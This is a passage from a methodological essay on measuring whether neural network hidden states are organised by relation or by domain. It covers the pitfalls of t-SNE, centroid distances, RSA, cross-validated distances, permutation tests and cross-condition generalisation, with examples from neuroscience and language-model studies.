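By the same reasoning, nearly identical data can produce completely different maps. Shrinking two datasets with different maps until all their distances are tiny doesn't change the maps, and neither does then adding 1 to every squared distance. All the distances are now close to 1, so the datasets almost agree, but each still has its original map. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points that were all almost equally far apart. Changing the squared distances by about 1 per cent produced strikingly different maps. Noise often makes the distances in high-dimensional data nearly equal too.

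Adding a single point can distort a t-SNE plot in a similar way. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

The average has this effect because it is closer to almost every point than the points are to one another. With noise of 1 in each of 2,000 coordinates, a point is about 45 from the centre of its cloud but about 63 from another point in the same cloud. If the two clouds aren't too far apart, the average of the whole dataset becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and takes probability away from their real groups. Researchers who want to mark a centroid on a t-SNE map should therefore not simply add it to the data, because it may have the same effect.

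By contrast, t-SNE hides ordinary outliers. However remote a state is, the probabilities t-SNE assigns to its possible neighbors add up to 1, so the map has to place it fairly close to something. Bergam and colleagues define an outlier's severity as its gap from the other points, divided by the diameter of those points or by 1, whichever is larger. They prove that no finished map of a large dataset can show a severity much above 3.3, however extreme the data. In practice, the maps seldom showed a severity above 0.2.

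In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. If a network's hidden states for a few questions from a new domain were very unusual, a t-SNE map could make them look ordinary.

### Real clusters that t-SNE misses

A t-SNE map without clusters is not good evidence that the data have none. Yang and colleagues collected five real datasets, including data from space shuttle records, forest radar and particle physics. In each dataset, most of the high similarities were between points in the same cluster. But the t-SNE maps looked like a single diamond full of small fragments, a ball or a "hairball".

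For the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other ways of searching for the best map, but t-SNE still didn't show the clusters. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show them, although its maps had a worse KL divergence, the measure t-SNE tries to minimize. The search for a good map therefore wasn't the problem, since the maps that scored better on this measure showed the clusters less well.

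These datasets are much larger than most collections of hidden states. The smallest has 58,000 points, so even a perplexity of 150 covers less than 0.3 per cent of them, which may be why large clusters broke into pieces. I wouldn't expect failures this severe in a plot of a few hundred states, but the results make it hard to treat a shapeless map as evidence against grouping.

Linderman and Steinerberger prove that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters in its early exaggeration phase, and later work extended the result to other kinds of well-separated data. But Yang and colleagues argue that real data rarely meet the conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires every pair of points in the same cluster to have at least a certain similarity, and in two standard test collections, 23 and 48 per cent of same-cluster pairs fell below that threshold.

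That objection is weaker than it may seem, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and t-SNE often produces a good map when they fail. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only whether strong clusters in the data will appear on the map. Someone interpreting a plot of hidden states needs the converse, that clusters on the map imply strong clusters in the data, and Bergam and colleagues' first theorem shows that this does not hold.

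### Using the plots to compare relation and domain

Perplexity can affect whether a t-SNE map seems to group states by relation or by domain. Suppose a researcher plots 50 states for each combination of four relations and seven domains, 1,400 in all, and each combination forms its own tight cloud. At a perplexity of 30, nearly all of a state's neighbours come from its own cloud. The map will show as many as 28 islands, and their arrangement will depend heavily on the random starting positions. Islands for progression might sit side by side in one run and be scattered in the next. At a perplexity of 150, a state's neighbours must include states from other clouds, so the arrangement starts to depend on whether the closest of these share its relation or its domain.

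It therefore makes sense to draw the map with several random seeds and several perplexities, and to trust only the groupings that persist. This guards against groupings that arise by chance in the search, but not against exaggerated ones, because an impostor dataset has the same maps as the original for any seed.

Each map should also appear twice, coloured once by relation and once by domain. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so the colours change only what a reader notices. If a map coloured only by relation shows two colours in every cluster, a reader could conclude that the states have no order when they are actually grouped by domain. The share of variance kept should appear next to each PCA plot, and a few later components are worth plotting in both colourings too.

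Neither kind of plot can replace distances measured in the original space. For the eight states in the table, the domain centroids are 8 apart and the relation centroids 2 apart. On the PCA plot, the domain distance is still 8, but the relation distance is 0.

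## Measuring separation by relation and by domain

The most direct measure in the original space is the average distance between centroids, which is probably what Hill and colleagues used. If m(r) is the centroid of all states with relation r, and ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of v, then

inter-relation distance = average of ‖m(r) − m(s)‖ over all pairs of relations r and s

The inter-domain distance is the same average over pairs of domains.

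The distance between two groups' centroids can be a poor guide to how easily a readout could tell the groups apart. Suppose the relation shifts each state by 0.5 in either direction along the first coordinate, the domain shifts it by 3 in either direction along the second, and other differences between the questions add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The relation centroids are 1 apart and the domain centroids are 6 apart, so the states seem to group by domain. But a flat boundary halfway between the relation centroids is 0.5, or five standard deviations, from each. Noise moves a state across that boundary only about three times in ten million, so a readout could identify the relation almost perfectly.

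### Shares of variance

Measures of spread compare the gaps between groups with the scatter inside them. Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, gives the standard formulas. For groups k with nₖ states and centroids m(k), and with m as the average of all states,

within = Σ ‖x − m(k)‖², summed over every state x in every group

between = Σ nₖ ‖m(k) − m‖², summed over the groups

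The between-group and within-group sums of squares add up to the total sum of squares. Researchers report either the ratio of the between-group sum to the within-group sum or the share of variance explained, which is the between-group sum divided by the total.

In the example, the relation contributes 0.25 per state to the between part. The within part is 9.02 because all the variation due to domain counts as scatter inside each relation, so the ratio is only 0.03. If we instead measure scatter inside each combination of relation and domain, the within part drops to 0.02 and the ratio rises to 12.5. Only the second ratio reflects how easy the relation is to read.

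With two labels, we can split the position of each combination's centroid, m(r,d), into three parts:

m(r,d) − m = [m(r) − m] + [m(d) − m] + [m(r,d) − m(r) − m(d) + m]

The first bracket is the effect of relation and the second is the effect of domain. The third is their *interaction*, the part specific to the combination. If every combination has the same number of questions, the total variance is the sum of the average squared lengths of these three parts and the noise, which is the scatter within combinations. In the example, domain accounts for 97.1 per cent of the variance, relation for 2.7 per cent, noise for 0.2 per cent and the interaction for none.

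A network can learn a relation well even if the relation explains only a small share of the variance in its hidden states. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Domain could well explain more of the variance than relation even in a network that handles both equally well, because a domain is often visible in a single panel, while recognizing a relation requires several.

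Lampinen and colleagues also fitted their regressions on one set of inputs and measured the shares on another. This matters because centroids always fit the states they were computed from too well. If 280 states of pure noise are split into 28 groups of ten, the groups will seem to explain 27/279 of the variance, or about 10 per cent.

### When the domain direction flips

Centroid distances can also miss a strong grouping entirely. In this made-up arrangement, the step from colour to size points up under progression and down under OR.

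| | Shape size | Line colour | Relation centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| OR | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Domain centroid | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | |

Within each relation the two domains are 6 apart, but the inter-domain distance is 0 because each domain centroid averages one state from the top with one from the bottom. The inter-relation distance is 2, so comparing the inter-relation and inter-domain distances misleadingly suggests perfect grouping by relation.

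The problem is visible in the variance shares. Ignoring noise, relation accounts for 10 per cent of the variance, domain for none and their interaction for 90 per cent. Another remedy is to calculate the distance between domains within each relation and then average the results, which gives 6.

The flip also affects the relation. A readout trained to tell progression from OR on shape size would rely mainly on the second coordinate and would get both colour states wrong. A study that reported only the two centroid distances would therefore show the clearest possible result in favour of relation, even though the network's code for relation doesn't carry over from shape size to colour.

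### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from distances between pairs of states or centroids instead of centroids for whole labels. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the method for brain recordings in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. A researcher makes a table of the distances between every pair of conditions, then a second table of the distances a hypothesis predicts. The correlation between the two tables measures how well the hypothesis fits.

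Here each condition is a combination of a relation and a domain, and there are two predicted tables. The first contains 0 for pairs that share a relation and 1 for all others, and the second does the same for domain. The 2019 puzzles have 28 combinations, which make 378 pairs. Of these, 84 share a relation, 42 share a domain and 252 share neither.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used a version of this for language models. They collected 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of seven relations (such as "antonym") and three prompt formats. For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, they calculated the cosine similarity of its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then correlated the table of similarities with two others, one marking which pairs shared a relation and one marking which shared a question type.

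Their tables compare individual prompts, and about a third of the pairs that share a relation also share the exact format. A head that responded only to specific combinations would therefore still get a positive score for relation. Leaving out pairs that share both labels removes this problem.

RSA can also fail to detect a small effect when a larger one is present. In the example with shifts of 0.5 and 3, pairs that share a relation are 6 apart. Pairs with different relations are 1 apart if they share a domain and 6.08 apart if they don't. Half of these different-relation pairs are closer than the same-relation pairs and half are further apart, so any rank correlation with the "same relation" table is exactly zero, even though a readout could identify the relation almost perfectly.

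The remedy is to fit both tables at once, using squared distances:

squared distance = a + b × (different relation) + c × (different domain)

The squared distances are 36, 1 and 37, and the fit gives a = 0, b = 1 and c = 36, which recovers both steps.

The two correlations also have different maximum values. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ_A when some hypotheses predict ties. It compares every pair of entries and subtracts the proportion that the two tables order differently from the proportion they order the same way. With 28 combinations, the maximum τ_A is 0.35 for perfect grouping by relation and 0.20 for perfect grouping by domain, because the domain table has more ties. For Spearman's rank correlation, the maximums are 0.72 and 0.54. The relation and domain scores are comparable only after each is divided by its maximum.

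### Distances that come from noise

Two groups can have identical true centroids and still appear well separated. Suppose we draw 20 states for each group from the same cloud, in 64 dimensions, with a noise variance of 1 in each. Each measured centroid misses the true one by a little in every coordinate, and squaring the differences stops the errors from cancelling. With p dimensions, noise variance σ² and n states per group,

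expected squared distance = true squared distance + 2pσ²/n

Here the extra term is 2 × 64/20 = 6.4, so the centroids will typically be about 2.5 apart even when the true distance is zero.

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, analyse this bias and its remedy, the *cross-validated distance*. A researcher randomly splits the states of each group into halves A and B, and calculates the centroids x̄ and ȳ of the two groups in each half. The estimate is

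D² = (x̄_A − ȳ_A) · (x̄_B − ȳ_B)

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero and the expected value of D² is the true squared distance. For the two identical groups, the expected value is 0 instead of 6.4.

An individual estimate can be negative, and researchers should keep the negative values, because setting them to zero would bring the bias back. They should also average the squared distances over all pairs of groups before taking a square root.

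Cross-validation makes the estimate less precise. When the true distance is zero, splitting the data in two doubles the variance, which raises the standard deviation of the squared distance in the example from 1.1 to 1.6. Splitting the data into M parts multiplies the variance by M/(M − 1), so ten parts increase it by only about 11 per cent.

There is a simple alternative that needs no split. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, discuss a correction that takes the average squared distance between states in different groups and subtracts the average between states in the same group. This amounts to

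D² = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² − sₓ²/nₓ − sᵧ²/nᵧ

where s² is a group's variance added up over all coordinates. In their simulations it was usually slightly more accurate than the cross-validated distances. They warn that correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two states) has no equally complete correction.

Shared material can distort the results of both methods. If the same picture or word appears in several questions, those questions' deviations from the centroid are not independent. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, and ordinary RSA favoured the hypothesis that paired neighbours in about 77 per cent of cases. With cross-validated distances, it favoured that hypothesis half the time. Cross-validation works only if the two halves of the data are independent, so all questions built from the same material should go into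 the same half.

Researchers who study networks can often generate more questions, which brain researchers can seldom do. With 2,000 states per group, the extra term in the example falls to 0.064. But the term grows with the number of dimensions, and for states with 4,096 dimensions it would be back to about 4.

### Unequal groups and unbalanced pairings

Having four relations and seven domains skews the comparison, because the same states form larger relation groups than domain groups. With 280 states of pure noise in 64 dimensions, each relation has 70 states and each domain has 40. The distances are about 1.3 for relation and 1.8 for domain, although neither label has any effect. In the 2019 puzzles, this bias would make the domain distance larger, so it can't explain why the relation distance was larger.

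Cross-validation removes only part of the problem. Suppose each of the 28 combinations has its own random location, with a variance of 1 in each of 64 dimensions, and relation and domain have no consistent effect. A relation centroid averages seven random locations and a domain centroid only four, so relation centroids will be about 4.3 apart and domain centroids about 5.6. Adding more questions won't change this, because the locations themselves differ. The expected shares of the variance between combinations are 11 per cent for relation, 22 per cent for domain and 67 per cent for the interaction. These shares are proportional to the degrees of freedom (the number of independent differences), which are 3, 6 and 18. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom makes them comparable. Another option is to repeat the analysis with every set of four domains, so that both labels have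 four groups.

Unbalanced pairings are more dangerous, since they can make one label look like the other. In the earlier example with shifts of 0.5 and 3, if 80 per cent of progression questions are about size and 80 per cent of OR questions are about colour, the progression centroid moves towards size and the OR centroid towards colour. The inter-relation distance rises from 1 to 3.7, almost entirely because of domain.

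The shares of variance also overlap in this case, because the same differences count toward both labels, as Lampinen and colleagues note. They avoided this by making their features statistically independent. If the questions already exist, a researcher can calculate a centroid for each combination and give all combinations equal weight, which brings the distance back to 1. If some combinations have no questions, the researcher can use a regression with both labels or limit the analysis to the relations and domains that occur in every pairing.

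### Scale, large coordinates and many dimensions

Doubling every number in a network's hidden states doubles all the distances between them, but a later layer can cancel the change by halving its weights. If relations are farther apart in one network than in another, the difference may therefore reflect only a larger overall scale. Shares of variance avoid this problem, as do distances divided by the typical scatter within a combination of relation and domain.

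The *Mahalanobis distance* takes that division further, by allowing for noise that is larger in some directions than in others. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, define its square, apart from a division by the number of dimensions, as

(x̄ − ȳ) Σ⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ

where Σ is the table of noise variances and covariances. In the example with shifts of 0.5 and 3, the relation centroids are 10 noise units apart and the domain centroids 60, so both labels are easy to read. With few states and many dimensions, the estimate of Σ is unreliable or has no inverse. The usual remedy is to shrink the covariances towards zero.

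A few very large coordinates can also dominate a measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models with 768 numbers per state. In two layers of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity between random words. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero. The states (180, 1) and (180, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although their second coordinates have opposite signs. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not those that most affected the models' predictions. Euclidean distance had similar problems.

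Timkey and van Schijndel recommend *standardisation*, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation. This can also matter for newer models than the ones they tested. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, a 2024 study of how models represent idioms, compared LLaMA2's cosine similarities before and after standardisation. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96 on one set of English sentences but only 0.65 on another.

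However, standardisation can change whether hidden states appear to group by relation or by domain. In the example with shifts of 0.5 and 3, each label has its own coordinate, so standardisation turns the distances of 1 and 6 into 1.96 and 2.00. Both pairs are valid, but the first measures distance in the space as the network scales it, while the second gives every coordinate equal weight. It is safest to report both.

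Finally, distances between individual states become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, none is below 20 and most are close to 25. If the earlier example of two noisy relations with centroids 8 apart had 300 dimensions instead of 64, states from different relations would be only about 5 per cent further apart than states from the same relation, but the boundary would separate the two relations as well as before.

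Similar distances are therefore less of a problem than they sound. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes cases in which the contrast between near and far points vanishes, yet a point's nearest neighbour is still the correct one. Powell tested 24 indices for choosing the number of clusters in up to 350 dimensions. For well-separated clusters, all but one index stayed as sensitive or became more so as the number of dimensions grew. The remedy is to compare averages over many states, preferably in noise units, and to put little weight on individual distances.

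### What to shuffle in a permutation test

A permutation test compares the real result with the results for shuffled labels. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use the standard formula

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (K + 1)

where K is the number of shuffles. The p-value can't be smaller than 1/(K + 1), so a test with 199 shuffles can't go below 0.005.

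What is shuffled determines which hypothesis is tested. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, explain that the shuffled data must be as likely as the real data if the hypothesis of no effect is true. Shuffling relation labels across all states breaks this rule when domain has an effect and relations are unevenly distributed across domains. It is better to shuffle relation labels only among questions from the same domain, because this preserves the differences between domains.

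Even that shuffle tests only whether relation makes some difference in at least one domain. If a network separated the relations in every domain, but in directions that were unrelated across domains, the p-value could still be tiny. To test for a common pattern, a researcher can keep each combination's states together and shuffle the relation names of whole combinations within each domain. For example, the progression and OR states for line colour might swap names while those for shape size keep theirs. The real inter-relation distance will then be larger than the distance in most shuffles only if the differences between relations are similar across domains. Four relations and seven domains allow billions of these shuffles. A two-by-two grid has only two distinct outcomes, so p can't be lower than 0.5.

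Testing the interaction requires a different procedure, because a shuffle would also destroy the separate effects of relation and domain. The Freedman–Lane method, which Winkler and colleagues recommend, first fits those two effects. It then shuffles the residuals, adds the fitted effects back and recalculates the interaction.

In RSA, a permutation test should shuffle the labels of whole conditions, not individual entries in the distance table. All distances from the same condition share that condition's noise, so the 378 distances between 28 conditions are far from independent.

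Searching for the best layer needs its own correction, because the best of many layers will score well by luck alone. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation grows with the number of comparisons. Each shuffle should therefore apply the same shuffled labels to every layer and keep the best score.

### States from one network

Recording more states from a single network cannot show what a training method usually does. Suppose a researcher trains one network with LABC and one normally, and records 10,000 states from each. A test that treats the states as independent could give a very small p-value, but that would show only that these two networks differ. It would not show that the training method is the reason, because two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights might differ just as much.

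For a claim about training, each network counts as one observation. The researcher calculates one score per network, such as its relation share, then shuffles the labels that say which method trained each network. With three networks for each of two methods, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. With eight per method, there are 12,870 ways, and the smallest p-value is below 0.0001. Adding questions makes each network's score more precise, but measuring how much scores vary between training runs requires more networks.

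### The minimum a study should report

A study that claims its hidden states group by relation or by domain should report at least:

- the layer and step the states come from, the number of questions for each combination, and whether the network trained on those combinations
- which domain supplies the label when a question has two
- the exact distance formula, with cross-validated distances for both labels, before and after scaling by the noise
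- the shares of variance for relation, domain, their interaction and the remaining scatter, measured on questions that played no part in fitting the centroids
- the same measures for shuffled labels and for an untrained network, since shuffling alone can't show how much of the grouping comes from learning
- the score of each network separately, with at least four networks per method if the study compares training methods
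- the accuracy of a probe in a domain it wasn't trained on, because none of the distances can replace that test.

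## Testing whether a relation is coded the same way in every domain

In the irregular two-by-two arrangement from the first section, a probe trained on both domains is perfectly accurate although the domains share no code for the relation. The same can happen in a larger grid. Two relations in seven domains make 14 centroids, and a flat boundary can divide 14 points into any two groups if they spread over 13 dimensions. A network with 64 numbers per state has more than enough dimensions for this. A probe trained on all seven domains could therefore tell progression from OR by fitting each domain separately. It would do equally well if it were trained with the two labels swapped in three of the domains.

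Bernardi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Probes could read all 35 splits from the last hidden layer almost perfectly, although the network had learned to report only two of them. Probe accuracy alone didn't distinguish those two from the other 33, but a stricter test did.

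### Leaving out a whole domain

The stricter test is *cross-condition generalisation*, the accuracy of a probe trained to read the relation in some domains and tested in a domain it has not seen. With D domains,

cross-condition generalisation = (1/D) Σ A(d), summed over the domains

where A(d) is the accuracy in domain d of a probe trained on all the others. For two relations, guessing gives 0.5.

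*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, with everyday objects in place of domains. Probes used the hidden states to predict whether an example showed high or low creativity. Probes trained on a brick, a stapler and a paperclip worked reasonably well on a bowl, but they were consistently less accurate than probes trained and tested on the same object.

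The held-out states for both relations should come from the same domain. Suppose a network's states encode only the domain. A probe trained on progression in size and OR in colour would learn to label all size states "progression" and all colour states "OR". Tested on progression in colour and OR in size, it would mislabel both and score 0, as if the states contained a reversed code for relation. Holding out a whole domain gives 0.5, which is the right score when the states contain no information about the relation.

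### The parallelism score

The *parallelism score* needs only centroids. If m(r,d) is the centroid for relation r in domain d, the step from progression to OR in domain d, scaled to length 1, is

v(d) = [m(OR,d) − m(progression,d)] / ‖m(OR,d) − m(progression,d)‖

and the parallelism score is the average of v(d)·v(e) over all pairs of domains d and e. Each product is the cosine similarity of two steps.

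In the parallelogram, the step is the same for size and colour, so the score is 1. A probe trained on either domain has its boundary at 2 on the first coordinate and classifies the other domain correctly, so cross-condition generalisation is also 1.

In the irregular arrangement, the score is the cosine similarity of the two steps, −8/(4√54), or −0.27. The probe trained on size gets both colour states wrong, as before. The probe trained on colour classifies a state as OR if −2x − 5y + 5z is above −4. That sum is 0 for progression in size and −8 for OR in size, so the probe gets both size states wrong too, and cross-condition generalisation is 0.

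The table adds three other arrangements. Each cell of coordinates gives progression first and OR second.

| Arrangement | Size | Colour | Parallelism, paired by domain | Parallelism, best pairing | Cross-condition generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | (0, 0), (4, 0) | (0, 4), (4, 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 8), (1, 8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slanted | (0, 0), (4, 0) | (3, 4), (7, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
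| Flipped | (1, 3), (−1, −3) | (1, −3), (−1, 3) | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Irregular | (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) | (3, 5, 0), (1, 0, 5) | −0.27 | 0.04 | 0 |

The stretched arrangement gets a perfect score on both measures even though its states form one cluster per domain. The earlier example, in which domain accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, also gets a perfect score on both, apart from a tiny error rate due to noise.

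The slanted arrangement has perfectly parallel steps, but moving from size to colour also shifts every state by 3 in the relation's direction, so the boundary at 2 puts progression in colour on the wrong side. Bernardi and colleagues warn that parallel steps don't guarantee transfer in this case, when noise skews the boundary, or when the test states lie much closer together than the training states.

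The "best pairing" column follows their version of the score, which tries every way of pairing conditions across the split and keeps the highest result. That suits researchers with no prior view of which conditions belong together, but it can give a high score even when a relation is coded differently across domains. In the flipped arrangement, pairing progression in size with OR in colour, and progression in colour with OR in size, gives two identical steps and a score of 1. Pairing by domain gives −0.8. A study of relations across domains should pair by domain.

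Scores below chance can be informative. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a probe learned to tell left from right using brain activity related to a participant's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 on activity related to the prey the participant had chosen and 0.32 on activity related to the prey they had not chosen. Both scores differed clearly from those for shuffled data, and the paper interprets the lower score as evidence of the same code with its direction inverted.

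### Recordings from monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues developed these measures for recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action changed for all four images without warning. Once the monkeys had experienced the change with one image, they did better than chance the first time they saw each of the other three, so they seemed to keep track of which set of rules, or *context*, applied. Two contexts, two actions and two outcomes (reward or none) make eight conditions, which again allow 35 even splits.

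The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Just before each image appeared, probes could decode most of the 35 splits, but very few carried over to conditions they hadn't been trained on. Probes for context carried over in all three areas. A measure of clustering alone would have detected this only in the hippocampus, so the stretched arrangement does occur in real neural data. After the image appeared, probes could still decode context with about 90 per cent accuracy in one prefrontal area, but probes tested on unseen conditions there performed at chance.

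Cross-condition generalisation for context was lower before errors than before correct responses, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, but these estimates were much noisier and the differences were not significant. This suggests that how the information is arranged matters more than how much there is, though the two measures fell by nearly the same amount in the prefrontal areas, so the contrast between them is weaker than the significance tests imply. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that a monkey could in principle make the same inferences from a large look-up table of trial sequences, with no general code for context.

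A general code can develop with practice. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* measures how much each neuron prefers one context over the other in two sets of stimuli with different colours. Early in learning, a neuron's preference in the first set did not predict its preference in the second (r = −0.15). By the end of learning, the two preferences were positively correlated (r = 0.37), and a probe trained on one set also worked on the other.

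Courellis and colleagues applied the approach to humans in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024). They separated sessions in which people inferred the change of context from sessions in which they didn't. According to Zeng and Wang's summary, before a stimulus appeared, the hippocampus had a context code that generalised across conditions mainly in the sessions with inference. While people processed the stimulus, codes for both context and pairs of stimuli generalised across conditions.

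Ueli Rutishauser, the study's senior author, told Medical Xpress (2024) that this was the "first direct demonstration" of the human hippocampus's involvement in learning abstract knowledge and in inference. The team's own post, *The shape of our thoughts*, says more cautiously that the results suggest an important role. Recordings alone can't show that inference depends on the region. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues, 2024) reports that mice need part of the hippocampus to infer a hidden state. But this doesn't show that the arrangement of activity there matters, because the region could be needed for other reasons.

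### A hidden context in language models

In June 2026, Zeng and Wang turned the task into text. Each line contains a pseudoword such as "baf" or "teq", a response (left or right) and an outcome ($25 or $5 for a correct response, $0 for a wrong one). Two contexts assign opposite correct responses to the same four pseudowords and alternate without warning in 10 to 16 blocks of 15 to 32 trials. The model reads all the completed lines and the next pseudoword, and its answer is whichever of "left" and "right" it scores higher. Because the completed lines contain the correct responses, a model learns of a switch from an unexpected correct response, whereas a human participant learns of it from a $0 outcome.

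After a switch, a model that learns each pseudoword separately will make a mistake on all four, while a model that infers the new context can get the other three right after one mistake. Zeng and Wang tested this in 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and ran 30 sessions with each. They dropped sessions in which accuracy just before the switches was not significantly above chance. In the remaining sessions, they counted inference as present if accuracy on the second pseudoword to appear after each switch was significantly above 50 per cent over the whole session, and as absent otherwise.

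This threshold is demanding because a session has at most 15 switches. Eleven correct answers out of 15 give p = 0.059, so a session with 73 per cent accuracy would count as having no inference. The "absent" group therefore probably includes some sessions with weaker inference.

Zeng and Wang took hidden states from just before and just after the pseudoword, in every layer except the first and last. They used only correct trials and sorted them into eight conditions, one for each combination of two contexts, two responses and two outcomes. For each of the 35 ways to split these conditions into two groups of four, they calculated ordinary decoding accuracy, cross-condition generalisation and the best-pairing version of the parallelism score. To measure generalisation, they trained a decoder on three conditions from each group, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged over all 16 ways of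 choosing them. They also regrouped the states by pseudoword and context and tested whether a probe for context carried over to pseudowords left out of its training.

The table gives the scores for context, from sessions without inference to sessions with it.

| Hidden states | Decoding | Cross-condition generalisation | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pseudoword | 0.895 → 0.921 | 0.884 → 0.911 | 0.598 → 0.702 |
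| After the pseudoword | 0.728 → 0.861 | 0.576 → 0.666 | 0.468 → 0.549 |
| After the pseudoword, regrouped | 0.788 → 0.862 | 0.754 → 0.850 | 0.407 → 0.495 |

Every score is higher in sessions with inference. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the steps are far from parallel, but unrelated directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. For the pseudoword itself, decoding and generalisation were near ceiling in both kinds of session, at about 0.99.

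The difference was largest in the top third of the layers, where, after the pseudoword, decoding of context rose from 0.701 to 0.881, generalisation rose by 0.155 and parallelism rose by 0.064. In the middle third, decoding barely changed (0.708 to 0.711). In the regrouped analysis, generalisation in the top third rose from 0.814 to 0.916. Pseudoword identity was already clear in the lowest third.

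Decoding in the lowest third rose from 0.346 to 0.449, but it was below chance in both groups, probably because of the trap described earlier. In 12 of the 16 splits, the held-out pseudowords differ between the two contexts, and the probe would get both wrong if a state recorded only the pseudoword. It would guess in the other four, so cross-condition generalisation would average 0.125 instead of 0.5. Ordinary decoding can have a milder form of this problem, because removing a test trial leaves its pseudoword slightly more common in the other context's training data. The trap may also explain why generalisation after the pseudoword is so much lower in the first analysis than in the regrouped one, so I would trust the regrouped one more.

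### Other differences between the sessions

Sorting sessions by whether inference succeeded doesn't rule out other explanations, the most obvious being model size. Inference was much more common in larger models (r = 0.83 across the 11 models), so the sessions with inference come disproportionately from those models. Larger models also had higher parallelism scores for context before the pseudoword, where Zeng and Wang found the biggest gain. Their permutation test shuffles the labels across all sessions, which treats sessions from the same model as independent and doesn't control for size. Shuffling labels only among sessions from the same model would control for it.

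Zeng and Wang also compared correct and incorrect trials in the sessions with inference, which avoids the problem of model size. The context geometry was weaker on incorrect trials, especially the parallelism score. However, many errors presumably come soon after a context switch, when nearly all the recent text still reflects the old context. Bernardi and colleagues used only errors that came more than five trials after a switch, but Zeng and Wang don't describe any such restriction.

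It is also hard to tell whether successful sessions arrange the context information better or just contain more of it. After the pseudoword, ordinary decoding improved more (by 0.133) than cross-condition generalisation (by 0.090). Before the pseudoword, the evidence for a change in arrangement is stronger, because parallelism rose by 0.104 while decoding rose by only 0.026.

Even if the finding holds, it concerns a hidden context, which is one of two rule sets in force for a stretch of text. Progression, by contrast, is a relation among the items of a single question. The four pseudowords are also much more alike than shape size and line colour, so carrying a code over from "baf" to "teq" requires little generalization. The results make it plausible that language models can use one code for an abstract variable across different content, but they don't show that models do so for relations.

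### Training the behaviour and training the geometry

Zeng and Wang also ran two training experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned the models to predict responses and outcomes in text from the same task with new pseudowords. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent. Three measures of how the models represented context also rose: decoding from 0.750 to 0.869, cross-condition generalisation from 0.591 to 0.666 (13 per cent) and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638 (33 per cent). The training objective didn't include geometry, so practice at the task was enough to change the geometry. The experiment doesn't show that this change caused the better answers, since both could follow from learning to track the context.

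The second experiment trained the geometry directly. The objective, called GeoStruct, took the average state for each of the eight conditions and penalised steps between them that were not parallel. For example, the step from one context to the other had to point the same way for every combination of response and outcome. The same rule applied to steps between responses and between outcomes. The models received no training in predicting text, yet the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent, and accuracy on the first trial that required inference rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

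The effect depended on which layers were trained. Training the lowest third raised that accuracy by 0.048, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Training the middle third raised it by 0.166 and the top third by 0.206. Context codes were also strongest in the middle and top thirds, which fits the idea that this geometry helps with inference.

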